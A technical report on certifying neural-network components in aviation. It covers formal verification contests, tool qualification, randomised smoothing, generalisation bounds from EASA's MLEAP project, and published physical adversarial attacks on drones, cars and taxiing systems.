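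Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It classifies 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is correct and stable for 66.0% of all the test pictures when every pixel may change by up to two grey levels. At eight grey levels, the figures for a second network are 57.2% and 35.5%. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a picture from the runway camera has a hundred times as many. Randomised smoothing works on larger networks, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

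Cofer also distinguishes simple networks from complex ones. He suggests that networks whose inputs are a few well-defined sensor values could qualify even at level A, with formal methods as one way to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. He excludes networks that take images as input. The contest results support this distinction, but the authorities' current limit of level C has no exception for small networks.

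### How a proof could earn certification credit

RTCA published DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, alongside the standard in 2011. Under it, a developer may replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Interval bounds are sound, although they sometimes fail to prove a true property.

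SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled range excludes a violation. It correctly answered all 60 questions about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, but its developer says such answers are unsound because a violation could lie between the samples, so they could not earn credit as formal proofs.

For the runway camera, the developers would first need the derived requirement that the reading move by no more than five metres when pixels change by up to two grey levels. They would then run a sound verification tool on each picture in the verification set and record the assumptions, for example that the tool analysed exactly the weights that will be used in flight. The proofs would count towards that requirement only. The developers would still have to show by other means that the readings are accurate, and do some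 testing on the aircraft's computer.

A mistake in the verification tool could hide a mistake in the network. DO-330, the companion standard on tool qualification, grades tools from TQL-1, the most demanding level, to TQL-5. A tool whose only risk is failing to detect an error needs TQL-5. If its results also justify leaving out other checks, DO-178C raises the requirement to TQL-4 for software at levels A and B. The runway camera is at level B, so its verifier would need TQL-4 if the developers used the proofs to justify dropping some tests.

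The contests suggest that this caution is sensible. In 2026, the organisers marked as wrong 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. Not all of these were false proofs, which could put an unsafe network on an aircraft. Some wrong answers are false counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955 wrong answers, which its developers attributed to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

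False proofs are also harder to notice. One 2026 entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, while the winner could settle only 123. ACT received full points because no other tool produced a counterexample. But the set's designers had removed the questions with easily found counterexamples, and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. The contest also includes networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, so wrong answers can be detected. Four tools got all 100 right, while a deliberately simple baseline tool got 14 wrong. A tool's developer could use a set like this as part of the evidence for qualification.

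Another approach is to check each proof with a separate program. For the two-input network at an ε of 0.15, the verifier could output its two cases with a pair of multipliers for each. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the multipliers are 1 and 3. The checker multiplies x₁ ≥ 0.45 by 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.25 by 3, then adds the results to get x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1.2, so y ≥ 0.2. In the other case, the multipliers 2 and 2 give y ≥ 0.4. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The checker is a much smaller program than the verifier, and a developer could qualify it instead.

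*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a version of Marabou that records a proof of its results. Each time Marabou splits a case, it adds the new equations and bounds to a proof tree. The researchers ran it on 180 ACAS Xu questions, and it found that the property held in 113 of them. The proof does not cover Marabou's simplification of the problem, which happens before recording starts. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) calls the resulting certificates the first for these networks. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs but has made them a long-term goal.

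Proof checking may become more important as AI systems write more of the verification tools. Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It answered 3,108 questions in the main track without error. TQL-4 requires evidence about how people specified and developed a tool, which could be awkward to supply for a program written this way. How the verifier was written matters much less if a qualified checker accepts the proof.

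### Real numbers and aircraft arithmetic

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but a flight computer usually stores numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 leaves 1. Two computers that run the same network but add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs.

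Rounding errors have already affected contests between verification tools. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one kind of hardware but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking the requirement by up to a millionth, 19 of the 190 proofs that one tool, NNV, had reported for the CIFAR-100 classifiers counted as wrong. The 2026 organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed software version. If a counterexample fell short by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the organisers did not use it to overrule another tool's proof. They acknowledge that their reference run also has rounding errors.

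An applicant can put a limit on the rounding error and subtract that limit from the proof's margin, but cannot rely on a contest rule to deal with the error. The size of the limit depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the weighted-sum network processes an all-white picture in 32-bit arithmetic. If the computer adds the 307,200 products one after another, the standard worst-case limit on the rounding error is nearly 150 metres. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs in pairs, and so on, the limit is about a centimetre. The real error would be far smaller than 150 metres in the first case, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. With the second order, the applicant loses only about a centimetre of the five-metre margin, but must make sure that the compiler keeps to that order.

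Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. Developers can also convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference unless a value overflows. A proof about the whole-number version then applies to exactly what the aircraft computes. Under DO-333, a developer who proves something about a model or source code already has to show that it still holds for the program on the aircraft.

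### Fog, camera movement and painted markings

Adding more local proofs will not close the gaps between the runway camera's test pictures. If each proof covers changes of up to two grey levels, covering every possible picture would take more than 10^500,000 proofs. Most of these pictures show nothing like a runway, but nobody has an exact description of the ones that do. When a network has few inputs, proofs can cover their whole range. One VNN-COMP set has 12 questions, each with two to six inputs, about whether safety functions for small control systems hold in every possible state. Three tools answered all 12 in 2026.

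Modelling how weather changes the picture is a better way to cover it than using a larger ε. Suppose fog of thickness *t* turns a pixel of brightness *x* into (1 − *t*)*x* + 200*t*. At a *t* of 0.5, a dark pixel of 40 becomes 120, a change of 80 grey levels. An ε of 80 would include the foggy picture, but also pictures in which the runway edges have disappeared or moved, and no useful network could pass. Because the changes in a foggy picture all depend on *t*, engineers can put an extra layer in front of the network that calculates the picture from *t*, and then verify the combination for every *t* from 0 to 0.5. The verifier then has one input instead of 307,200. This formula treats the whole picture alike, whereas real fog hides the far end of the runway more than the near end, so the applicant would have to validate a more realistic one.

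Tools can handle changes in lighting in the same way. In the 2026 contest, two tools solved every question in a mixed set of 120, which included some reused questions about a smooth change of brightness across a picture.

Rotation and camera movement are harder, because the brightness of a pixel can jump when an edge passes over it. The MetaRoom set in VNN-COMP covers small camera movements indoors. Its designers calculate the lowest and highest brightness of each pixel during a movement and let every pixel vary freely between them. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted six. But each case covers only a tiny movement, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees either way. An airliner on approach at 70 metres per second travels 0.01 millimetres in about a seventh of a microsecond. Covering every combination of position and angle within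 one metre of movement and one degree of rotation would take 100 million proofs at this scale.

The taxiing network mentioned earlier avoids this problem with a second network that generates the camera picture. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier analyses both networks as one, so a single proof covers every picture that the generator can produce within a range of positions and headings. It checks whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula. In both years, α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 cases and found a counterexample to the other. These results are closer to what a certifier wants to know about a runway camera than any result about grey levels. But the proofs do not cover scenes that the generator cannot produce, so the applicant would need separate evidence that the generator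 represents real taxiways well enough.

A painted panel beside the runway is one thing missing from such a generator. The applicant could define a set for it directly by letting a square of 30 by 30 pixels take any brightness while the rest of the picture stays fixed. The weighted-sum network would fail, since those 900 pixels can move its reading by up to 23 metres. For a network that might pass, the applicant would have to cover all 275,561 possible positions of the square in a picture of 640 by 480 pixels. At 100 seconds per proof, a single picture would take most of a year on one machine, although a tool could save time by treating neighbouring positions together. The panel also grows and changes shape in the picture as the aircraft descends, so the applicant would have to repeat the work for other sizes and angles.

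## Statistical bounds on failure under perturbation

A proof covers every input in a set, but verification tools can handle only small sets of camera images. Sampling works on a network of any size, because it only requires running the network many times. Its results come with a probability, whose meaning depends on the method. Randomised smoothing gives a distance within which no change to the input, chosen or random, can alter the output. Sampling around an input estimates how often a random change alters the output. A generalisation bound limits how much worse the average error can be in service than in development. Only randomised smoothing limits what an attacker can do, and only for small changes.

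### A vote among noisy copies

Suppose a classifier labels the runway in each approach picture "clear" or "occupied". Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the picture and adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the output.

Let *p* be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Then no change to the picture smaller than

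*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can give a different label the majority. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a σ of 0.25 and a *p* of 0.99 give an *R* of 0.58. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud. The attacker gains most if the 1% of copies with the other label all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. That boundary is 2.33σ from the centre of the cloud, so a shift of 2.33σ puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote. The argument doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it holds for a network of any size.

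The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, not the largest change to any one pixel. A radius of 0.58, or 148 grey levels, covers a change of 148 levels to one pixel, about 15 levels to each of 100 pixels, or only a quarter of a level to each of the runway camera's 307,200 pixels. The requirement discussed earlier, two grey levels at every pixel, corresponds to a distance of 4.3, and the painted panel to a distance of nearly 12. Even if the network gave the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, a radius of 4.3 would require a σ of about 1.2, so the network would have to find the runway through noise with a standard deviation greater than the difference between black and white.

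The runway network outputs a distance instead of a label, so its developers would take the median of its readings on the noisy copies. By the same argument, a change of 0.58 cannot push the median outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the original readings. For the simplified weighted-sum network, this range extends 8.2 metres either side of the median. An attacker allowed a change of 0.58 can move that network's reading by 8.2 metres, so the bound is exact in this case.

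### Confidence is cheap, copies are not

The computer can only estimate *p* from a limited number of copies. If the true probability is *p*, the chance that all *n* copies agree is *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to *q*, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives a lower bound on *p* of *q*^(1/*n*). With 100,000 unanimous copies and a *q* of 10⁻⁹, *p* is at least 0.99979 and *R* is 0.88. Making *q* a million times larger, at 10⁻³, would only raise *R* to 0.95.

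The sampling error can therefore be made small enough to meet even aviation's limits. A camera that takes five pictures a second takes 18,000 an hour, so a *q* of 10⁻⁹ per picture allows up to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ false guarantees per hour. Cutting *q* to 5 × 10⁻¹² brings the hourly figure below 10⁻⁷ and reduces *R* only from 0.88 to 0.87.

The computation required during operation is a bigger obstacle. Under the example requirement, the position is invalid if the newest picture is more than 200 milliseconds old, so the system needs at least five pictures a second. The figures in the table are based on that rate, a σ of 0.25, a *q* of 10⁻⁹ and a unanimous vote.

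| Copies per picture | Lower bound on *p* | *R* | Network runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.813 | 0.22 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.51 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.9979 | 0.72 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.99979 | 0.88 | 500,000 |

A thousand copies seems a sensible compromise. Using more helps only if the network gives nearly all of them the same label, because at 99% agreement the certified radius never exceeds 0.58, however many copies are used.

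On the ground, developers would run the copies in parallel on a graphics processor. EASA notes that existing guidance on aircraft hardware does not account for features of these processors such as non-deterministic pipelining, and that the processors will need their own guidance. The applicant cannot avoid the added computation in flight by running the vote only in the laboratory, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network alone.

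Aviation prefers repeatable software, and a flight computer can give repeatable results by adding the same stored noise every time. But the formula assumes that the noise is independent of the picture. An attacker with a copy of the unit could violate that assumption by reading out the stored noise and designing a picture to fool the system when that noise is added.

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the vote is correct and the radius *R* is at least a stated value. Developers have to choose σ carefully because stronger noise increases *R* but hides detail, such as a small aircraft at the far end of the runway.

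### Random changes near an input

gRoMA and DEM also use random copies, but they support a weaker claim. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, start from the 10⁻⁹ per hour that authorities accept for catastrophic failure conditions. If regulators tolerate sufficiently rare failures, they argue, a network may have some adversarial inputs as long as these are rare enough.

gRoMA, an earlier tool by Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, measures this for one output class at a time, because robustness differs a lot between classes. It estimates the probability that two inputs at most ε apart get nearly the same confidence score for the class. The definition does not settle how to draw the first of the two inputs. A uniform draw from all possible pictures would produce almost nothing but static, so the score depends on which pictures the tester samples.

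The weighted-sum network would get an almost perfect score. If every pixel changes by a random amount of up to two grey levels, the probability that the reading moves by five metres is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. An attacker who can change each pixel by the same amount can move the reading by 61 metres. An average over random changes does not limit an attacker, who chooses the changes deliberately. The comparison with 10⁻⁹ also mixes units, because the aviation limit is a rate per flight hour and gRoMA's probability is per random change to an input.

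DEM, short for DNN Enable Monitor (a DNN is a deep neural network), checks individual outputs in operation:

1. The network labels the input.
2. The monitor makes 1,000 random copies within a distance ε of the input.
3. It counts how many copies keep the label.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, the monitor accepts the output. Otherwise it flags the output for further analysis, for example by a human expert.

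Katz and colleagues expect an adversarial input to be an isolated error, so many randomly perturbed copies of it should get a different label. To set ε and the threshold, they collected ordinary images and attacked versions of them, tried about 150 values of ε with every possible threshold, and kept the combination that best separated the two groups. They did this separately for each class, with a weight of 0.7 on attacked images and 0.3 on ordinary ones.

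The tests of the monitor used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range. The table compares DEM with LID, an older detector that uses the network's internal values, for four of the ten classes on the ResNet network.

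| Class | Ordinary pictures accepted, DEM / LID | Attacked pictures flagged, DEM / LID |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% / 76% | 99% / 54% |
| Ship | 88% / 79% | 96% / 57% |
| Airplane | 63% / 81% | 92% / 54% |
| Cat | 51% / 74% | 91% / 52% |

DEM caught far more attacks than LID in every class, but it also flagged nearly half of the ordinary cat pictures. A human cannot review flagged pictures during a landing, so a runway camera with this monitor would have to discard them. A variant with two thresholds sends only the uncertain middle group to a human. Its targets were 85% precision on ordinary pictures and 80% on attacked ones, and it missed them in 13 of 40 cases.

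Katz and colleagues concede that their results as a whole do not meet aerospace requirements, but write that success rates in some classes are high enough. The data do not support that claim for any class. The frog test used 452 attacked pictures. Even if the monitor had caught all of them, the most one could conclude from the formula for a unanimous vote, with 95% confidence, is that it misses fewer than 0.7% of such attacks. Katz and colleagues also hope that the method can one day satisfy level A, but note that earlier proposals for certifying neural networks reached only levels D and C.

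The assumption about glitches is another weakness. When an attacker moves the weighted-sum network's reading by 61 metres, randomly perturbed copies of the attacked picture give readings within centimetres of the same wrong value, so a monitor that counts agreement would accept it. The attacks in the experiment were not designed to evade the monitor, so the detection rates do not show how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

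This objection does not apply to smoothing, which outputs the vote itself, whereas DEM outputs the network's own label and uses the vote only as a warning. The radius in smoothing limits how far any small change can shift the vote but, like a proof of local robustness, does not show that the vote is correct.

### Generalisation bounds

Neither method predicts how often the runway network will be wrong in service. A developer knows the network's average error on the training pictures, but its average error on future pictures may be higher, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. Under objective LM-04, EASA asks the applicant to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning an upper limit on this gap that holds with a stated probability. Under objective LM-14, EASA then asks the applicant to check the limit against the test data.

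EASA gives a classic formula from statistical learning theory as an example. Let *N* be the number of training pictures and *q* the accepted chance of being wrong. The third quantity, *d*, is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. Then

gap < √[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*q*)) / *N*].

More data tightens the limit, and a more flexible family of models loosens it. For a small network with a *d* of 10,000, three million training pictures and a *q* of 5%, the limit is 0.15, so even a network with no errors in training could be wrong on 15% of pictures in service. With a *d* of one million, the limit is 0.77. The developers would need more than 10¹⁵ pictures to lower the small network's limit to 10⁻⁵.

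The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model in the family, including those that merely memorised the training images. EASA concludes that the bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", but does not rule out tighter bounds in the foreseeable future.

EASA also suggests computing bounds from test results. These bounds need a large separate test set, but they do not depend on the model's complexity and are far tighter than bounds that do. In the earlier example, the runway network made 30 errors on three million test images. If the images were independent, the network's true error rate would be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence.

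The test set only supports this figure if the developers did not use it to choose the network. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn that testing several models on the same test data can invalidate the guarantee unless it is carefully controlled. They also say that inputs in service must come from the distribution identified during development. An attacker deliberately supplies inputs that violate this condition.

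### What MLEAP found

EASA expected the MLEAP project to refine the means of compliance for LM-04 and LM-13. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project between May 2022 and May 2024. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded it, with a budget of €1.475 million (EASA, 2024). The European Commission delegated its management to EASA, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's notice on the final report.

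EASA's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers 13 published bounds. The consortium first tried most of them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. It measured errors by cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so a useful bound on the gap has to be well below that.

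For six networks with 0.6 million to 22 million parameters, the bounds calculated before training ranged from 1.8 to 62,218. After training, the lowest bound was still 1.2, while the measured gap was at most 0.4. The bounds were also unreliable for choosing a network. Among the fully connected designs, selecting by the bounds would have meant choosing the one with the fewest layers, but the consortium's tuning experiments pointed to one with eleven.

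The consortium then shrank one of the networks to 424,810 parameters to see how far the limits would fall:

| After training | Original network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Zhang's bound | 11 | 6.4 |
| McAllester's bound | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Catoni's bound | 14.4 | 0.8 |
| Hardt and colleagues' bound | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| Measured gap between test and training loss | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Test accuracy | 91% | 89% |

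Getting two limits below 1 reduced accuracy by two percentage points. The lower limit, 0.54, is doubtful because its theorem assumes a convex loss function, which has no false minima where training can get stuck. The loss functions of neural networks are generally not convex. With the other limit, 0.8, the loss could be as high as about 1 once the training loss is added. At that loss, the network gives the correct class a typical probability of 37%.

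On a real aviation task, transcribing air traffic control radio, the generalisation bounds were too loose to be useful both before and after training. In the same experiment, Airbus's speech model got 11% of the words wrong on recordings from French airports, which matched its training data, and 91% wrong on recordings with other accents and place names. Even a tight bound could not have predicted this increase, because generalisation bounds assume that training and service data come from the same distribution.

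The executive summary of *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, is more positive about small networks. It reports that some bounds are precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The good results came from small networks with a large volume of data. The collision avoidance system ACAS Xu fits that description, since its tables hold about 600 million possible inputs. But a developer who has the complete table can run the network on every entry, which takes a week at a thousand entries a second, and does not need a bound for those inputs.

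An experiment with extra training data suggests that two of EASA's objectives conflict. The consortium added slightly rotated and shifted copies of the clothing pictures to the training set. The loss on the test pictures fell as the training set grew from 60,000 to 100,000 pictures, then rose as it grew further. The consortium attributes the rise to the training set no longer representing the test set. The adversarial inputs that EASA suggests adding under LM-13 do not come from the operational distribution either, so retraining on them undermines a bound under LM-04 that assumes the training data do. A bound computed from an untouched test set avoids this problem.

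### How long a failure-free test must be

A safety assessment needs a failure rate per flight hour, and the most direct evidence is a long test without failures. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ, this chance must be at most 5%, so *T* must be at least about 3/λ. The table's last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

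| Failure condition | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

One observed failure raises the number of hours required for a major condition from 300,000 to 474,000. As with smoothing, the requirement grows slowly with confidence. Cutting the chance of a wrong conclusion from 5% to 10⁻⁹ takes only seven times as many hours, while demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

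The runway camera works only during the approach. If flights last two hours on average, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows one failure in 50,000 approaches, and the developers need 150,000 approaches without a failure. They cannot shorten the test by counting pictures, because successive pictures are nearly identical. At five pictures a second and a minute per approach, three million pictures come from only 10,000 approaches. Simulated approaches are quicker to collect, but the applicant then has to show that the simulator produces failures as often as real flights do.

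### Which claim could feed a safety assessment

Only the test-based estimate has the form of the reliability figure EASA wants for a learned component. It is realistic for minor and major failure conditions (levels D and C), the range EASA initially accepts. At level B, where the runway camera belongs, testing alone would take decades, so the applicant would have to rely on other equipment to catch the camera's errors. In every case, the figure applies only to flights without an attacker.

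Smoothing could support the robustness requirement at the same levels as a proof, but its radius is not a failure rate. DEM's detection rates could at most be one input to assessing a monitor, and only for the kinds of attack tested. Generalisation bounds based on the training data add little for camera networks at any level.

The developers could also combine local guarantees with test statistics. They could draw 30,000 approaches at random and try to prove, for every picture in them, that no change of up to two grey levels moves the reading by more than five metres. If every proof succeeded, they could state with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 10,000 contains a picture in which such a change could cause a larger error. This bound holds however many times attackers try, as long as their changes stay within two grey levels. The nine million proofs, at 100 seconds each, would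 take a thousand machines about ten days.

MLEAP's results suggest how far current networks may be from passing. The consortium tried to prove that a network classifying craters in space images gives the same output when every pixel changes slightly. According to EASA's presentation of the project, the better of two methods succeeded for 1,212 of 1,312 images when pixels could change by one level, but for only 157 when they could change by two. The consortium could not tell whether the network or the method caused the failures. Even the 92% at one level would be too low for a landing camera, because about 23 of the 300 pictures in an approach would lack a proof, and an attacker may need only a few of them.

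## What attack experiments show

When a proof fails, as with some of MLEAP's crater pictures, an attack experiment can sometimes show that the network is at fault by finding a small input change that spoils the output. If the search finds no such change, the network may still be at fault. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, advise manufacturers to try proof first, use attack tests where a network is too large for proof, and add defences or retrain the network if it fails.

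Most attack experiments count how often the model produces a wrong label. A certifier also needs to know what the attacker knew, whether the attack altered stored images or a real scene, and how the attack changed the aircraft's path. Few aviation experiments provide all of this information.

### Umbrellas against tracking drones

The most complete evidence comes from small drones that follow a person. A neural network draws a box around the person in each picture, and the flight controller moves the drone to keep the box the same size. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so if the network draws the box a quarter too small, a drone that should stay 12 metres away moves in to 9 metres. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih et al., 2025) used patterns printed on umbrellas to produce this error.

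In the first tests, the researchers knew the tracking network's weights. For safety, they carried the drone by hand, moving it forward until the tracking box returned to its original size. The two most refined patterns brought the drone within half a metre of the umbrella from all seven starting distances (6 to 12 metres), while the simpler patterns never did.

They then flew three consumer drones ten times each, without knowing the networks inside.

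| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

In one flight, the controller's display showed the DJI Mini 4 Pro moving forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5. Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate between 26% and 88%. Only one of the printed patterns worked on these drones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter models lack a tracking check that the DJI Mini 4 Pro has.

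An attacker may also want to choose where the aircraft goes. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes flying patches that could let an attacker who knows a drone's neural network take control of the drone. Attacks that only make the network's estimate less accurate don't give the attacker this control, and might even improve the drone's performance by accident.

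### Detectors that look down, and detectors that look for a runway

The attack that works best in digital tests may not work best in physical ones. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had trained to find cars in overhead images and whose weights they knew. In digital tests, printed strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 85.51% on average. When they put real prints in front of a camera, a sheet on the car's roof worked better because it stayed visible, reducing confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. A tester who printed only the patch that did best digitally would have underestimated the physical threat. Adding simulated weather to make the patches more robust did not reliably help.

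Older patterns are also less effective against newer networks. Quaranta (2025) tested published patches on drone detectors, found that they had limited effect, and then designed new ones using knowledge of the networks.

The evidence is thinner for runways. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists attacks among three significant challenges for learned runway detectors, along with computing time and the varying size of the runway in the image. It proposes training on attacked images at several organisations that do not pool their data. It reports good results under attack on LARD, a collection of synthetic and real approach images. These results measure detection and do not show where an aircraft would have touched down.

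### From a wrong output to a wrong path

Taxiing studies are more relevant, although most search for scenes that cause failures without assuming an attacker. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a team at Berkeley tested TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position from a wing camera. A search program chose the starting conditions, and TaxiNet then steered the aircraft in a flight simulator for 30 seconds. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, so a wrong estimate counted only if it took the aircraft outside that limit. The team also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but dropped it because it hardly affected the network.

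*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 metres a second and takes one picture a second. If one wrong reading turned the plane ten degrees off course, it would drift 0.9 metres before the next picture, so an attacker would have to fool the network at least twice in a row to push it past a limit of 1.5 metres. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) also used simulation. It searched for taxiway scenes that make the controller perform its task worse, then retrained part of the system on them.

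*ReLUSyn* (2021) constructs attacks on two collision avoidance systems, ACAS Xu and the similar open-source HCAS, with the goal of making an intruder hit the protected aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) warns that a wrong advisory could direct a pilot towards the intruder.

The effect of a wrong advisory depends on which advisory replaces the correct one, and a success rate based on labels does not measure this. ACAS Xu can advise a weak turn of 1.5 degrees a second or a strong turn of 3 degrees a second. After ten seconds at 100 metres a second, a strong right turn has moved the aircraft 256 metres to the right, and a weak one 130 metres. An attack that changes "strong right" to "weak right" therefore reduces separation by 126 metres, while one that changes it to "strong left" reduces it by 512 metres.

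### Signs, shadows and production cars

Driver-assistance systems are the closest deployed products to machine-learning components in aviation. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks that hide a road sign on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not know the cars' networks, so they designed the attack patterns on public ones. They ran 30 combinations of attack, sign and car three times each. Two combinations worked every time and 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks.

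Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. These three cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the camera could detect it. To make a false sign appear, the attacker has to succeed only once. If there are *n* independent moments and the attack works with probability *p* at each, the overall chances are

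P(hide) = *pⁿ* and P(appear) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

A hiding attack that must work at all 20 of 20 moments, with a 90% success rate at each, succeeds overall only 12% of the time. An appearing attack that needs to work only once succeeds 88% of the time, even with a 10% success rate at each moment. These figures treat the moments as independent, which successive pictures are not, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some published attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6% once they accounted for the system's memory, even when the attacker knew the network.

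Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were on a car with it. In a landing system, memory would help against an attack that stops the system from detecting the runway, but it would prolong the effect of a false runway detection, which is the more dangerous error.

Lane keeping resembles the runway camera more closely, because its output steers the vehicle continuously. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) attacked lane detectors with patterns of light and shade on the road surface. In simulation, up to 100% of runs ended in a violation such as leaving the road. In a real test, a car fitted with the Comma 3X driver-assistance unit left its lane. In a separate study, 83.6% of participants did not notice the patterns.

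### Do laboratory attacks overstate the risk?

There is a good case that attack experiments overstate the risk to aircraft in operation. Researchers usually have the network's weights, good weather and many attempts, and success rates can fall sharply on real products. Some of the failures they find also matter little in operation. ACAS Xu experts accepted the adversarial inputs in *DeepSafe* (2017) as valid, but described them as border cases that were not crucial enough to be of interest. Unlike a consumer drone, an airliner also has a crew and other sources of position data. An attacker can also try to disrupt a landing without understanding neural networks, by sending forged radio signals to a conventional instrument landing receiver.

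An attacker who chooses the target and method can expect a higher success rate than the average across products. On one car model, two of the attacks worked in every run. All aircraft of a type would carry the same frozen network, and an attacker could rehearse on a second-hand camera unit. Failed attacks are also less conclusive than they look, because three failures in three runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 63%.

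The car tests are therefore good evidence that ready-made attacks often fail on unfamiliar products, but they reveal little about what an attacker who owns the product and has time to study it could do.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Random changes of one grey level barely move the simplified weighted-sum network's reading, but changes chosen using the network's weights move it by nearly 31 metres. Even a million failed random changes would therefore not show that the network can withstand a targeted attack.

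Even a search that uses the weights can miss a picture that causes a large error. If the developers round the reading to the nearest metre, a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the output, so the search has no direction to follow and stops where it began. The network passes the test, although the picture that shifts the reading by 31 metres still exists. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, would find that picture by working on the unrounded sum.

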